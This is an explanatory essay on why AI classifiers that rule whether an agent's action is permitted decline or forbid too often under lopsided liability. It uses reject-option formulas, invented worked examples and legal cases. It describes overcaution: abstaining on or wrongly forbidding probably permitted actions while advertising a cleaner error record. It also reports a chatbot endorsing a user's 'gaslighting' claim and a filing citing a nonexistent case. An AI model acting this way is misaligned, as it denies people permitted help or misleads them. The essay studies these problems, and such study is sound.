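# Why AI systems that advise on permitted conduct decline to rule too often: liability, blame and possible remedies

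## What an advisory classifier does, and what it means to decline

An advisory classifier is an AI system that tells an AI agent whether a proposed action is permitted or forbidden under a set of rules. The agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as placing orders, sending files and signing up for services. Before acting, the agent can describe the action to the classifier and wait for an answer. An answer of "permitted" or "forbidden" is a ruling, and an answer of "no ruling" is an abstention. The classifier's operator is the company, agency or other body that runs it and is responsible for it.

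People can sue or criticise an operator over a wrong ruling, but they seldom do so when the classifier declines to rule. The operator therefore has an incentive to let the classifier decline more often than is good for the agents and the people they serve.

There is little direct evidence on such classifiers. The closest evidence concerns language models that decline to answer, human-run bodies that give advance rulings, and professionals who decide defensively. Each differs from an advisory classifier in important ways.

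### A purchasing agent asks a question

Suppose an online furniture retailer lets an AI agent handle its purchasing. The agent has found a new supplier that would ship sofas from its own warehouse directly to customers. To do so, the supplier needs each customer's name, address and phone number, and perhaps a note that the customer is home only after six. The agent's query describes the action (passing these details to the supplier with each order) and the purpose (delivery). It includes facts the agent knows, such as that the retailer's privacy notice mentions "delivery partners" and that the draft contract bars the supplier from using the data for anything else. It also names the rules to apply, here the retailer's data policy and the privacy law of the country where the customers live.

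If the answer is "permitted", the agent can send the data, place the order and keep the ruling as a record of why it did so. If the answer is "forbidden", the agent holds the data back. It can then look for an alternative, such as shipping the sofas through the retailer's depot or asking customers for consent, and submit the revised plan to the classifier.

A "no ruling" response gives the agent no new information about whether its plan is permitted. The agent can ask someone in the retailer's legal department, add facts and try again, stay with the old supplier, or go ahead on its own estimate. Its choice depends largely on a default that someone set beforehand. Every abstention then has the effect of a ban that nobody decided on if the default is to hold back, or of permission if the default is to go ahead.

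### Classification institutions

The idea that agents need a source of rulings owes much to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University. She set it out with Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "classification institution" to mean whatever produces a group's shared labelling of conduct as acceptable or punishable, such as a court, a council of elders, or just a habit of discussion that settles into a predictable pattern.

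The theory starts from punishment, whereas most theories of norms start from obedience. People keep to a rule largely because others will criticise, shun or stop trading with those who break it. Punishing others is a burden, and it only works if people punish the same things, so the group needs a single scheme. In a small band, members can learn the scheme by watching one another. As a group grows, more cases arise that the common understanding does not cover, and members come to want an identifiable body that resolves ambiguities, fills gaps and settles disagreements. If that is right, such a body exists mainly to rule on ambiguous cases, and it leaves most of its job undone if it declines them.

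The paper's example is close to the furniture retailer's. An agent selects suppliers for a large retailer from among perhaps thousands, too many for humans to supervise constantly. A local official urges the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election, and many people on social media accuse another supplier of not paying its taxes. To settle questions such as whether the agent may take any of this into account, the paper proposes "Model Specification Institutions", bodies whose members are chosen through democratically determined procedures rather than by AI developers. Each would write a specification of acceptable conduct, produce worked examples, and provide or support an interface that agents can query in real time. A retailers' trade association might set one up. Hard questions would go to a human jury or to a service that predicts what such a jury would decide,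 which is in effect an advisory classifier. Real jury cases would regularly correct its predictions.

A language model is an obvious candidate for the work because it can read an action described in ordinary words, apply a general text to it and answer within seconds. Human institutions may not be legible to AI agents or able to keep up with their speed and volume, as Hadfield (2025) points out in *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI researchers. But a model's answer doesn't have authority just because it is fluent. On Hadfield's account, the elders or the Supreme Court have authority because it is common knowledge that everybody else will look to them in deciding what to punish. If the retailer's lawyers, its customers and the privacy regulator all ignore the classifier, its "permitted" is only a forecast, though possibly a good one, of how they will react.

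Agents would not need a classifier if they could infer local rules by watching others, but so far they do this unevenly. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer agent in a small debating group whose members shared their reasoning only with those who followed an unstated rule, such as replacing a common word with an invented one. An agent with only a memory of earlier debates failed to learn the rule. Agents with an added module for inferring rules did better, but they also copied the members' meaningless quirks, even when doing so used up a limited word allowance.

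Newer models look better on that last point. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether agents can complete tasks while following norms that nobody tells them. It added an irrelevant habit to eight settings in which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score. The model kept that score in six of them and never mistook the habit for the norm. Across the whole test, however, even the best model, Opus 5, completed the task while keeping to the norm only 55.3% of the time, although it completed the task 95.7% of the time. Agents might do better if they could ask a source about the norms, but neither experiment included one.

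Most of this has only been proposed. One exception is the simulation in *Normative Modules* (2024), in which agents had to find out which institution their community really followed, and learned to disobey an institution that enough other agents ignored. In 2025, Hadfield described real-time classification interfaces as still to be built. An AI Frontiers article that followed a workshop Hadfield co-hosted in August 2026 still presented more basic infrastructure, such as IDs and registration for agents, as proposals. Perhaps the closest thing in practice is the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a classifier checks actions before they run.

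### Abstention, prohibition and refusal

The philosopher Daniela Schuster's *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) offers a useful way to distinguish "no ruling" from "forbidden". She considers questions with a fixed set of full answers, such as whether a tumour is malignant or benign. An abstaining system can return an output outside that set, just as a person can suspend judgment, which is different from disbelief. "Forbidden" is a full answer, so someone can check it, appeal against it and show that it was mistaken. "No ruling" cannot be mistaken in the same way because it makes no claim about the action, and this is a good part of why it appeals to operators.

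A chatbot's refusal to help differs from an advisory classifier's abstention. A chatbot that will not write a fraudulent email is withholding its own help, and the user will usually infer that the request was improper. The advisory classifier has been asked only to rule on the plan, not to send the delivery data itself, so it can decline to rule without implying anything against the plan. Research on chatbot refusals is therefore indirect evidence about abstention, and a count of refusals cannot be used as a count of abstentions.

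The simplest abstention mechanism that Schuster describes has two stages. The system first computes an answer as if it could not abstain, and estimates how likely that answer is to be right. It then abstains if the estimate is below a confidence threshold. A variant withholds a fixed share of answers, such as the least certain tenth. Other systems learn to abstain during training, for example from cases that people have labelled "abstain". Schuster discusses conventional classifiers and excludes text-generating models, but an operator can put the same two-stage check around a language model that has only three possible outputs. In that design, the system computes an answer even when the agent never receives it.

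### The human forerunners

Government agencies issued advance rulings long before anyone tried to automate them. A US taxpayer can ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) how the law treats a planned transaction before filing a return. The IRS replies with a letter ruling, which applies the law to the facts the taxpayer stated. That taxpayer can ordinarily rely on the ruling, but other taxpayers cannot. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, write no-action letters telling a firm that they would not recommend enforcement if it went ahead as described, though they have recently stopped doing some of this work.

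The IRS also publishes a list of what it will not rule on. The edition for 2026, Rev. Proc. 2026-3, appears in the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025) and has four parts:

- questions on which the IRS will not rule;
- questions on which it will "not ordinarily" rule, so that a taxpayer must show "unique and compelling reasons";
- questions under study, closed until the IRS publishes a position;
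- matters for which an automatic approval procedure takes the place of a ruling.

Automatic approval works more like a standing "permitted". The other parts of the IRS list are no-ruling areas, classes of questions on which the operator has announced in advance that it will not rule. Taxpayers can plan around those. But the IRS also turns down individual requests that fall outside the list, and the list doesn't show how many. "Forbidden" can also be hard to distinguish from "no ruling", because an IRS office that is about to rule against a taxpayer first offers the chance to withdraw the request. Some requests that would have received an adverse ruling must therefore end with no ruling.

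### Good reasons to decline

The most obvious reason to decline is a missing fact. If the purchasing agent has not said which country the supplier stores its data in, any ruling would rest on a guess, so it is better for the classifier to decline and name the missing fact. The IRS also asks for missing information, and gives the taxpayer 21 days to send it. Other questions depend too much on particular facts for the IRS to settle by letter. Its no-rule list includes the market value of property and whether a swimming pool's primary purpose is medical care.

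Unsettled rules are another reason to decline. A new privacy statute may leave open whether a "delivery partner" can be a firm that also sells to the public. Schuster uses the term ambiguity for cases where more than one answer looks likely, and separates them from outliers, which are inputs unlike anything in the training data. If the supplier wants to deliver by drone and film the customer's garden on the way, the law may be clear and the training data may simply contain nothing similar. Better training data could fix that, but only a court or legislature can settle what the statute means. The IRS will not rule on an issue it has lost in court while it is deciding whether to accept the decision or litigate further. It may still rule, "using its best efforts", when the answer does not seem reasonably certain, if that serves tax administration.

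Some questions lie outside the operator's authority. An operator that the retailer has hired to interpret its data policy cannot speak for a foreign privacy regulator, just as the IRS will not rule on how a treaty affects the other country's own taxes. Such questions are easily confused with ones that the rules leave to the agent's choice. If nothing stops the retailer from preferring suppliers with blue vans, the right answer is "permitted". Wynn and colleagues count permissions as norms in general, so that people's freedom to choose their books is as much a norm as a ban on blasphemous ones.

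Several of the IRS's reasons for declining to rule apply poorly to a classifier. The IRS cites limited resources, will not consider hypothetical situations or alternative plans, and mostly declines to confirm what published law already makes clear. This is sensible when each ruling takes up officials' time. But a classifier can answer one more query with very little computation, and agents need help precisely when choosing between alternative plans. An operator might still worry that agents will submit many variants of a plan to find the limit of what a rule permits.

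### Counting rulings and abstentions

Suppose agents send the classifier 100 queries, and it rules on 60 and abstains on 40. Its coverage, the share of queries that receive a ruling, is 60%. Two of the 60 rulings are wrong, one a "permitted" that should have been "forbidden" and one the reverse. Its selective error, the share of rulings that are wrong, is therefore 2 in 60, or 3.3%. Abstentions do not count toward this figure. A classifier that ruled only on the easiest query could have a selective error of zero with a coverage of 1%, so neither number means much without the other.

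In 20 of the 40 abstentions, facts were missing, the rules were unsettled or the question lay outside the operator's authority. In the other 20, the classifier had an answer and was 90% confident in it, but the operator had set the threshold at 95%. At a threshold of 90%, the classifier would have given those 20 answers. If it is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, about 18 of them would have been right and two wrong.

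| Threshold | Rulings | Abstentions | Wrong rulings | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 40 | 2 | 60% | 3.3% |
| 90% | 80 | 20 | 4 | 80% | 5% |

Over-abstention means declining queries on which a ruling would have been better than no ruling for those affected, including the customers as well as the retailer. The coverage figure alone doesn't show whether the classifier should have given those 20 answers. If a wrong "permitted" exposes thousands of home addresses and an abstention requires one call to the legal department, the higher threshold may well be correct. If each abstention delays deliveries for a week and a wrong ruling is easy to reverse, the classifier has over-abstained 20 times.

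Defensive abstention is over-abstention caused by the operator's wish to avoid liability or blame. An operator that is held responsible only for wrong rulings will count the 20 withheld rulings as two errors avoided and ignore the 18 correct rulings that the agents never received.

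## How unequal blame raises the confidence threshold

An operator that is held responsible for wrong rulings but not for failing to rule will set a higher confidence threshold than the people affected would choose. A rule from early research on pattern recognition can be used to calculate how much higher.

### The reject-option rule

*Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) traces the practice of abstaining below a fixed level of confidence to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970. Chow worked on character recognition, where a machine can reject a character instead of guessing what it is. Computer scientists still call the ability to abstain the "reject option".

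Suppose a right ruling is worth r, a wrong one costs L and an abstention costs c. If the classifier's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected value of giving it is

p × r − (1 − p) × L

The value of abstaining is −c. Giving the answer is at least as good as abstaining when

p × r − (1 − p) × L ≥ −c

Collecting the terms that contain p gives p × (L + r) ≥ L − c. The classifier should therefore rule when

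p ≥ (L − c) / (L + r)

The classifier's highest acceptable chance of error is one minus the threshold, or (r + c) / (L + r). The numerator is what people lose when the classifier withholds an answer that would have been right, since they miss the benefit r and bear the cost c. The denominator is the difference in value between a right ruling and a wrong one. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the same ratio with all three outcomes written as costs.

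The tolerable chance of error falls if L rises or if r or c falls. Multiplying all three by the same number leaves it unchanged, so heavy liability does not raise the confidence threshold if the operator also gains proportionally more from right rulings and loses proportionally more from abstentions.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes grading language models by the same rule. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose t / (1 − t) points. Answering would then raise a model's expected score only when its confidence is above the threshold t. For a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is nine points.

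*Removable Defects* (2026) treats the threshold as an economic quantity rather than an engineering constant, because it should change whenever the stakes do. Any operator can put its own stakes into the formula and get its own threshold, even if its classifier is as accurate as before.

### An invented example

Suppose a well-calibrated classifier receives 1,000 queries. All the numbers in this example are invented.

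For society, meaning everyone the rulings affect, a right ruling is worth 1 unit, a wrong ruling −5 and an abstention −0.5. Society's confidence threshold for ruling is therefore (5 − 0.5) / (5 + 1) = 0.75.

The operator gains only 0.2 units from a right ruling, since most of the benefit goes to the agent's owner and its customers. It loses 10 units from a wrong ruling, through lawsuits or bad publicity, and 0.05 from an abstention, because hardly anyone complains. Its confidence threshold is therefore (10 − 0.05) / (10 + 0.2), or about 0.975.

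| Confidence | Queries | Right if it rules | Wrong if it rules | Value to society of ruling | Value to society of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 600 | 588 | 12 | 528 | −300 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 180 | 20 | 80 | −100 |
| 0.80 | 120 | 96 | 24 | −24 | −60 |
| 0.60 | 80 | 48 | 32 | −112 | −40 |

At society's threshold, the classifier rules on every query except the 80 at 0.60 confidence, so its coverage is 92%. It gets 864 rulings right and 56 wrong, so the net value to society is 864 − (56 × 5) − (80 × 0.5) = 544. At the operator's threshold, it rules only on the 600 queries at 0.98 confidence, so its coverage is 60%. It gets 588 right and 12 wrong, and the net value to society is 588 − (12 × 5) − (400 × 0.5) = 328.

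The system loses the missing 216 units by declining the 320 queries at 0.90 and 0.80. Declining them prevents 44 wrong rulings, which saves 220 units, but it also withholds 276 right rulings worth 276 units, and the extra abstentions subtract another 160 units. The queries at 0.90 account for 180 of the 216 units, and those at 0.80 for the other 36.

As the threshold rises, it takes more abstentions to prevent each further error. Declining queries at a confidence of 0.60 prevents one error for every 2.5 abstentions. Preventing one error takes 5 abstentions at 0.80, 10 at 0.90 and 50 at 0.98. This follows from a general result of Chow's. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates it as showing that extra abstentions reduce errors with diminishing returns, and that the number of errors prevented per extra abstention at any point equals the chance of error tolerated there. Society's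 values justify up to 4 abstentions per error prevented, while the operator's justify almost 41.

On its own values, the operator is behaving sensibly. It loses about 22 units at its own threshold and would lose 391 at society's.

The classifier would decline just as many queries even if liability were not excessive. Suppose the courts made the operator pay exactly 5 units for each wrong ruling, the full harm to society. Its threshold would fall only to 0.95, and the classifier would decline the same 400 queries, because the operator would still get only a fifth of the benefit of right rulings and bear only a tenth of the cost of abstentions. Even that small share of the cost does a good deal to limit abstentions. If liability were again 10 units and the operator bore none of the cost of abstentions, its threshold would rise above 0.98 and the classifier would decline all 1,000 queries.

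An operator that accepts no errors is in a worse position still. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) surveys algorithms that start from a list of possible rules, one of which is correct, and eliminate those that prove wrong. An algorithm that may never make a mistake has to abstain whenever the remaining rules disagree. With a million possible rules, it could abstain up to 999,999 times. The limit falls to 2,000 if the algorithm may make one mistake, and to 300 if it may make two. These are worst-case limits for an idealised problem in which the algorithm learns the right answer after each abstention, which an advisory classifier often would not.

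### A better record and worse-off users

The operator's classifier looks better at the higher threshold. Its selective error falls from 56 in 920, or 6.1%, to 12 in 600, or 2%. The record omits the 276 correct rulings that the classifier now withholds. The operator can truthfully advertise that 98% of its rulings are right, although the classifier has not improved and the classifier's value to society has fallen by 40%.

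The share of all queries that end in a wrong ruling also falls, from 5.6% to 1.2%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes this share from the error rate among the answers a model releases, and notes that some statistical guarantees cover only the former. A classifier that never ruled would satisfy any such guarantee.

How systems rank depends on how heavily errors are penalized. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) illustrates this by re-scoring published results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and Claude 3 Haiku only 5%. But Haiku declined three quarters of the questions and made far fewer errors, so it ranked above GPT-4o when a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained. Both models are now old, but only the change in ranking matters here. Under Ravikumar's test, a system is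 better than one that always abstains if its accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds the threshold. The over-cautious classifier passes easily, because its accuracy is 98% and society's threshold is 75%, so it is still worth having, though much less useful than it could be.

Something similar has happened with surgeons. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania adopted public report cards for coronary bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) used national data on Medicare patients and found that providers became more selective about whom they treated. Health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients, and the study concluded that the report cards reduced welfare, at least in the short run. One benefit was that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for complex cases, according to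 *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, NBER's summary of the study.

The review *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a survey that asked New York cardiac surgeons about two equally risky operations, a bypass whose outcome would be made public and a repair of a torn aorta whose outcome would not. About 66% said they would be less likely to perform the bypass. This finding may not fully apply to AI systems, because a patient whom one surgeon turns away can end up with a better surgeon, whereas an agent that gets no ruling may have nowhere better to ask.

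### Wrongly permitting and wrongly forbidding

A wrong "forbidden" might only cost the furniture retailer a good supplier, while a wrong "permitted" could do its customers far more harm. To separate the two, let q be the probability that the action really is permitted, P the cost of wrongly permitting and F the cost of wrongly forbidding. Comparing each ruling with an abstention, as before, gives two thresholds. The classifier should answer "permitted" when

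q ≥ (P − c) / (P + r)

and "forbidden" when

q ≤ (r + c) / (F + r)

The system should abstain when its probability falls between the two thresholds. With society's values and a cost of 5 for either error, this band runs from 0.25 to 0.75. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) presents Chow's rule for two classes as a similar band, which is symmetrical because both errors have the same cost.

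P affects only the upper edge of the band and F only the lower one. Tortorella (2000) likewise shows in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* that one can find the best position for each edge separately. Suppose an operator shares all of society's values except that its loss from a wrong "permitted" is 20 instead of 5. The upper edge moves from 0.75 to 0.93 and the lower edge stays at 0.25. The classifier then gives "no ruling" on some actions that are probably permitted, but it forbids the same actions as before.

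Suppose instead that the operator gets little blame for wrongly forbidding, so F is 1 instead of 5. The lower edge rises to 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, where it meets the upper edge, and the abstention band disappears. The classifier answers "forbidden" whenever it is less than 75% sure that an action is permitted, so it forbids even an action it considers 70% likely to be permitted. Coverage is 100%, so anyone who counted only abstentions would find nothing wrong. If wrongly forbidding is no worse for an operator than abstaining, the operator always does better by answering "forbidden" than by abstaining.

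Whether a cautious operator abstains or forbids too much will therefore depend on how often wrong prohibitions are discovered. The risk of an appeal gives the operator some reason to prefer "no ruling" to "forbidden", but many agents will drop the plan instead of appealing, and then nobody finds out that the prohibition was wrong. An operator with a limit on abstentions could also stay within it by forbidding more.

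Tortorella tested the two-threshold rule on medical data, using a small neural network to predict which women in a group had diabetes. In four of the runs, the penalties for errors rose while the value of right answers and the penalty for abstaining stayed the same. When the penalty was 50 for a missed case and 25 for a false alarm, the best policy was never to abstain. At 100 and 50, the network abstained on 15% of the women with diabetes and 18% of those without. At 400 and 200, it abstained on 70% and 57%. The experiment shows how sharply abstention can rise when only the penalties for errors increase, but it is not evidence of how operators behave, because the penalties were assumed and the network was a conventional classifier.

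### How far the assumptions hold

The loss of 216 units depends on the classifier being well calibrated. If its answers to the queries marked 0.90 and 0.80 were right only 70% of the time, it would be better for society if the classifier declined them, and the operator's threshold would leave society 96 units better off than a threshold of 0.75.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* that language models tend to overestimate their competence. Even a model that attempts the right number of questions may choose the wrong ones. After one form of training, a small model chose to attempt 82.4% of a set of maths questions, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but its choice between attempting a question and passing it on was correct only 79% of the time.

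Calibration may not carry over to new kinds of question, either. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) calibrated a threshold of 0.75 on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another. On the second set, the calibrated threshold did worse than a prompt that simply offered "I abstain" as a possible reply, though the models largely ignored the thresholds stated in their prompts.

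An operator can therefore defend a high threshold as a safety margin against overconfidence. This defence is plausible, but it can be tested by checking how often the withheld answers would have been right. A single higher threshold may also be the wrong remedy for overconfidence. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule, which uses one threshold for all classes, is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for each class do better. More generally, Mao and colleagues report that a threshold on confidence is suboptimal unless the predictor is the best possible. One alternative is to train a separate component that decides when to abstain.

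The formula also requires known costs, and Guan and colleagues point out that the costs of errors are usually unknown. This matters more for the queries at 0.80 than for those at 0.90. With society's r and c unchanged, ruling at 0.80 is worthwhile only if a wrong ruling costs less than 6.5 units, not far above the assumed 5, while at 0.90 the limit is 14. Costs also vary from query to query. A confidence of 0.90 might be enough for a question about packaging but far too low for one about medical records, so an operator that uses one threshold for both will be too cautious about the first or too bold about the second.

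Guarantees about a chosen threshold often assume that cases are independent, or at least that their order carries no information. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) makes such an assumption. But many agents may ask about the same clause of a law. Suppose all 200 queries at 0.90 depend on one such clause. The expected value of ruling on them is still 80 units, but the actual result will be either a gain of 200 or a loss of 1,000. People might reasonably prefer to abstain and accept a certain loss of 100, and an operator that would go bankrupt if it lost 1,000 has even more reason to. It would be better still for a court or regulator to settle the meaning of the clause once, so that the classifier could rule on all the remaining queries.

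### What competition would change

The operator loses so little from an abstention partly because its users stay. If the retailer could easily move to a rival classifier, every abstention would risk losing a customer, and the operator's c would rise. But with the operator's other values unchanged, c would need to reach 0.82 before the classifier ruled on the queries at 0.90, and 1.84 before it ruled on those at 0.80. Both figures are higher than the 0.5 that society loses from an abstention. Competition would work much better if it also let the operator earn more from right rulings. If r rose from 0.2 to 1, a c of 0.1 would be enough for the queries at 0.90.

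Users may have no useful alternative, however. A trade association might require its members to use a particular classifier. And if Hadfield is right that a classification institution has authority because everyone looks to it, a rival that rules more often is of little use to a retailer whose regulator ignores that rival's rulings.

Some users may not want to leave an adviser that abstains. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with help from an AI. The AI always gave advice to some participants, and for others it withheld advice on randomly chosen decisions. The advice was equally good in both groups, and participants never learned whether it had been right. Abstention made people who considered themselves experts more likely to accept the advice they did get, but it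 tended to make people with less confidence in their expertise less likely to accept it. An adviser that abstains can therefore gain influence over some users without being more accurate. These users were human, though, and a company whose agents log every delay might be less tolerant of abstention.

Competition can also push the threshold too low. On most popular benchmarks for language models, a right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. L and c are then zero, so the threshold is also zero and guessing is always the better strategy. Of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". An operator competing on such a leaderboard would want its classifier to rule on the 80 queries at 0.60, which would leave society 72 units worse off than abstaining.

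The retailer chooses the classifier, but its customers' addresses leak when the classifier wrongly answers "permitted". Retailers that can switch classifiers are likely to leave one that often forbids their plans for one that permits them. Operators would then have a reason to permit too much, and liability for wrong permissions might be the main thing stopping them.

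## What operators face for a wrong ruling and for none

The operator in the invented example lost 10 units from a wrong ruling and 0.05 from an abstention. Real operators cannot look up such figures because courts have decided few claims over AI advice, but the legal rules do explain the gap. Most claims against an adviser are based on something the adviser said, so a claimant usually has no case when a classifier abstains. There are exceptions, and a company can also lose a good deal from blame that never leads to a court case.

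### Wrong advice

After a death in the family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a traveller who had already flown could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, published on another page of the website, did not allow applications after travel. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

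To succeed in a claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. If the chatbot had replied that it could not answer questions about bereavement fares, the claim would have failed for lack of an untrue or misleading statement, even if Moffatt had paid full fare because the chatbot gave no answer.

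The sum was small, and a small-claims decision does not bind other courts. But a classifier tends to repeat its mistakes. If 10,000 customers had relied on the same answer and lost the same amount, the damages would have totaled C$6.5 million.

English law has long protected people who decline to give advice. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, decided in 1963, an advertising agency had relied on a bank's favourable reference for a company that then failed. Skrine's *Mind Your Words* recounts the three options that Lord Reid, one of the judges, described for people who know that someone is relying on their skill and judgement. They can keep silent or decline to answer, answer while making clear that they accept no responsibility, or answer without any such qualification. Only the third creates a duty to take care. The case's headnote, as reproduced by the legal research service Alexi, places the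 duty on someone who "chooses to give the information or advice" without a disclaimer.

The bank, which won the case, had taken the second option. *Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller* points out that the agency sought the reference on the basis that the bank took no responsibility for it, and that the bank's reply included an explicit disclaimer. An operator could likewise attach a disclaimer to each "permitted", which would reduce its loss from wrong rulings without adding abstentions. But a ruling that the operator disowns is less useful to a retailer that keeps rulings as proof of its own care. Operators also can't count on disclaimers to work. *Moffatt* left open whether a term in Air Canada's contract would have protected it, because the airline never produced the term.

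A more recent account of English law is the legal statement on AI harms that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published in July 2026. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, the taskforce concluded that a business cannot escape responsibility for false information just because a chatbot produced it. Developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not foresee. The law firm Freshfields adds that liability is more likely when a company presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf. An operator that sells rulings under its own name presents its chatbot this way. The statement is guidance and does not bind the courts, according to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

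A wrong "forbidden" can also be a negligent misstatement, but few people are in a position to sue over it. The rejected supplier neither received the ruling nor relied on it. The retailer relied on it but would have to prove how much it would have earned from a contract it never signed.

### Advice without a licence

An adviser can also face legal penalties for giving correct advice. In most of the United States, only licensed lawyers may practise law for others, and the ban applies even when the advice is correct.

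Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) is trying to apply that ban to a chatbot. It sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago in March 2026. According to its complaint, a policyholder named Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim and agreed never to reopen it. A year later Dela Torre wanted to reopen it, and a lawyer explained that this was impossible. Dela Torre uploaded the lawyer's correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether it amounted to gaslighting. ChatGPT agreed that it did, according to the account of the allegations in Kalish's (2026) *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. Dela Torre dismissed the lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 court filings, one of which cited a case that did not exist. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging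 ChatGPT practised law without licence*.

Nippon claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract, helped Dela Torre abuse the court process, and practised law without a licence. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to Mealey's *OpenAI* (2026), the company argues that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts likely outputs, so it cannot practise law or have the knowledge that the contract claim requires. Nippon replies that a company is responsible for its tools, and that OpenAI knew of the chats because it monitors them. The case was still pending in October 2026, when Kalish set out both sides' arguments.

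The plaintiff, Nippon, is the company on the other side of the dispute from ChatGPT's user. Third parties could likewise sue a classifier's operator, since a wrong "permitted" can harm people who never asked for a ruling or agreed to the operator's terms. If ChatGPT had declined to discuss the settlement, Nippon would have had no basis for any of its three claims.

A misstatement claim raises L, the operator's loss from a wrong ruling. A licensing claim also reduces r, the operator's gain from a right one, because a correct ruling is unlicensed too. Suppose this exposure turns the operator's gain of 0.2 units into a loss of 0.1. The confidence threshold becomes (10 − 0.05) / (10 − 0.1), slightly more than 1. No classifier can be more than 100% sure, so it would decline every query on that subject, including the ones it was certain to get right.

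It is unclear whether a classifier's rulings would count as practising law. Nippon's complaint quotes an Illinois definition that covers "all advice to clients" on legal matters, and a ruling on a privacy statute seems much like such advice. A ruling on the retailer's own data policy seems less like it, and a retailer that runs its own classifier has no outside client.

Operators can respond by changing their terms of use as well as the model. Nippon says that OpenAI changed its terms on October 29, 2025 to prohibit people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. That was four months before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit cannot have caused the change. Such a term also restricts the user and does not by itself make the model decline.

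The original version of New York bill S7263 would have gone much further than the Illinois statutes. It would have prohibited a chatbot's owner from letting it give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if it came from a person. Anyone harmed could have sued, and the owner could not have avoided liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* predicted that companies might tightly constrain, filter or abandon chatbots for legal and health information. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who also runs an AI company, made a similar forecast in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), and thought that people who could not afford a lawyer would suffer most. Both predictions come from lawyers,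 one of whom has a business interest, and nobody has observed the effect.

The bill's sponsor described a narrower aim in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (Gonzalez, 2026), saying that a chatbot could still give general information and advice as long as it did not pose as a licensed professional. The Senate rewrote the bill along those lines in May 2026. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025) would now prohibit an operator from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed practitioner. It no longer allows private lawsuits, but the attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day. Disclaimers would still be no defence, although an operator would not be liable if a user deliberately got around its safeguards.

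Under the second version, a cautious company could let its chatbot go on answering questions as long as it stopped claiming to be a lawyer, whereas under the first the safe course was for it to stop answering. The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records that the Senate sent it to its Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, and MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) reports that lawmakers adjourned that same week. Even if the bill passed, it might not cover an advisory classifier, because it defines a chatbot as a system that simulates human-like conversation, which hardly describes software that gives other software one of three answers.

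### Defective software

From December 9, 2026, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. A claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Only individuals can claim, and they can recover for death, injury, property damage and the loss of data they do not use professionally.

The directive does not cover pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. Nor does it cover an invasion of privacy on its own. So if the classifier wrongly permits the furniture retailer to pass on its customers' addresses, the directive gives neither the retailer nor the customers a claim, though data protection law may. The same will be true of most rulings about contracts, data and purchases. Strict product liability is narrower still in the UK, where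 it typically applies only to AI built into a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*.

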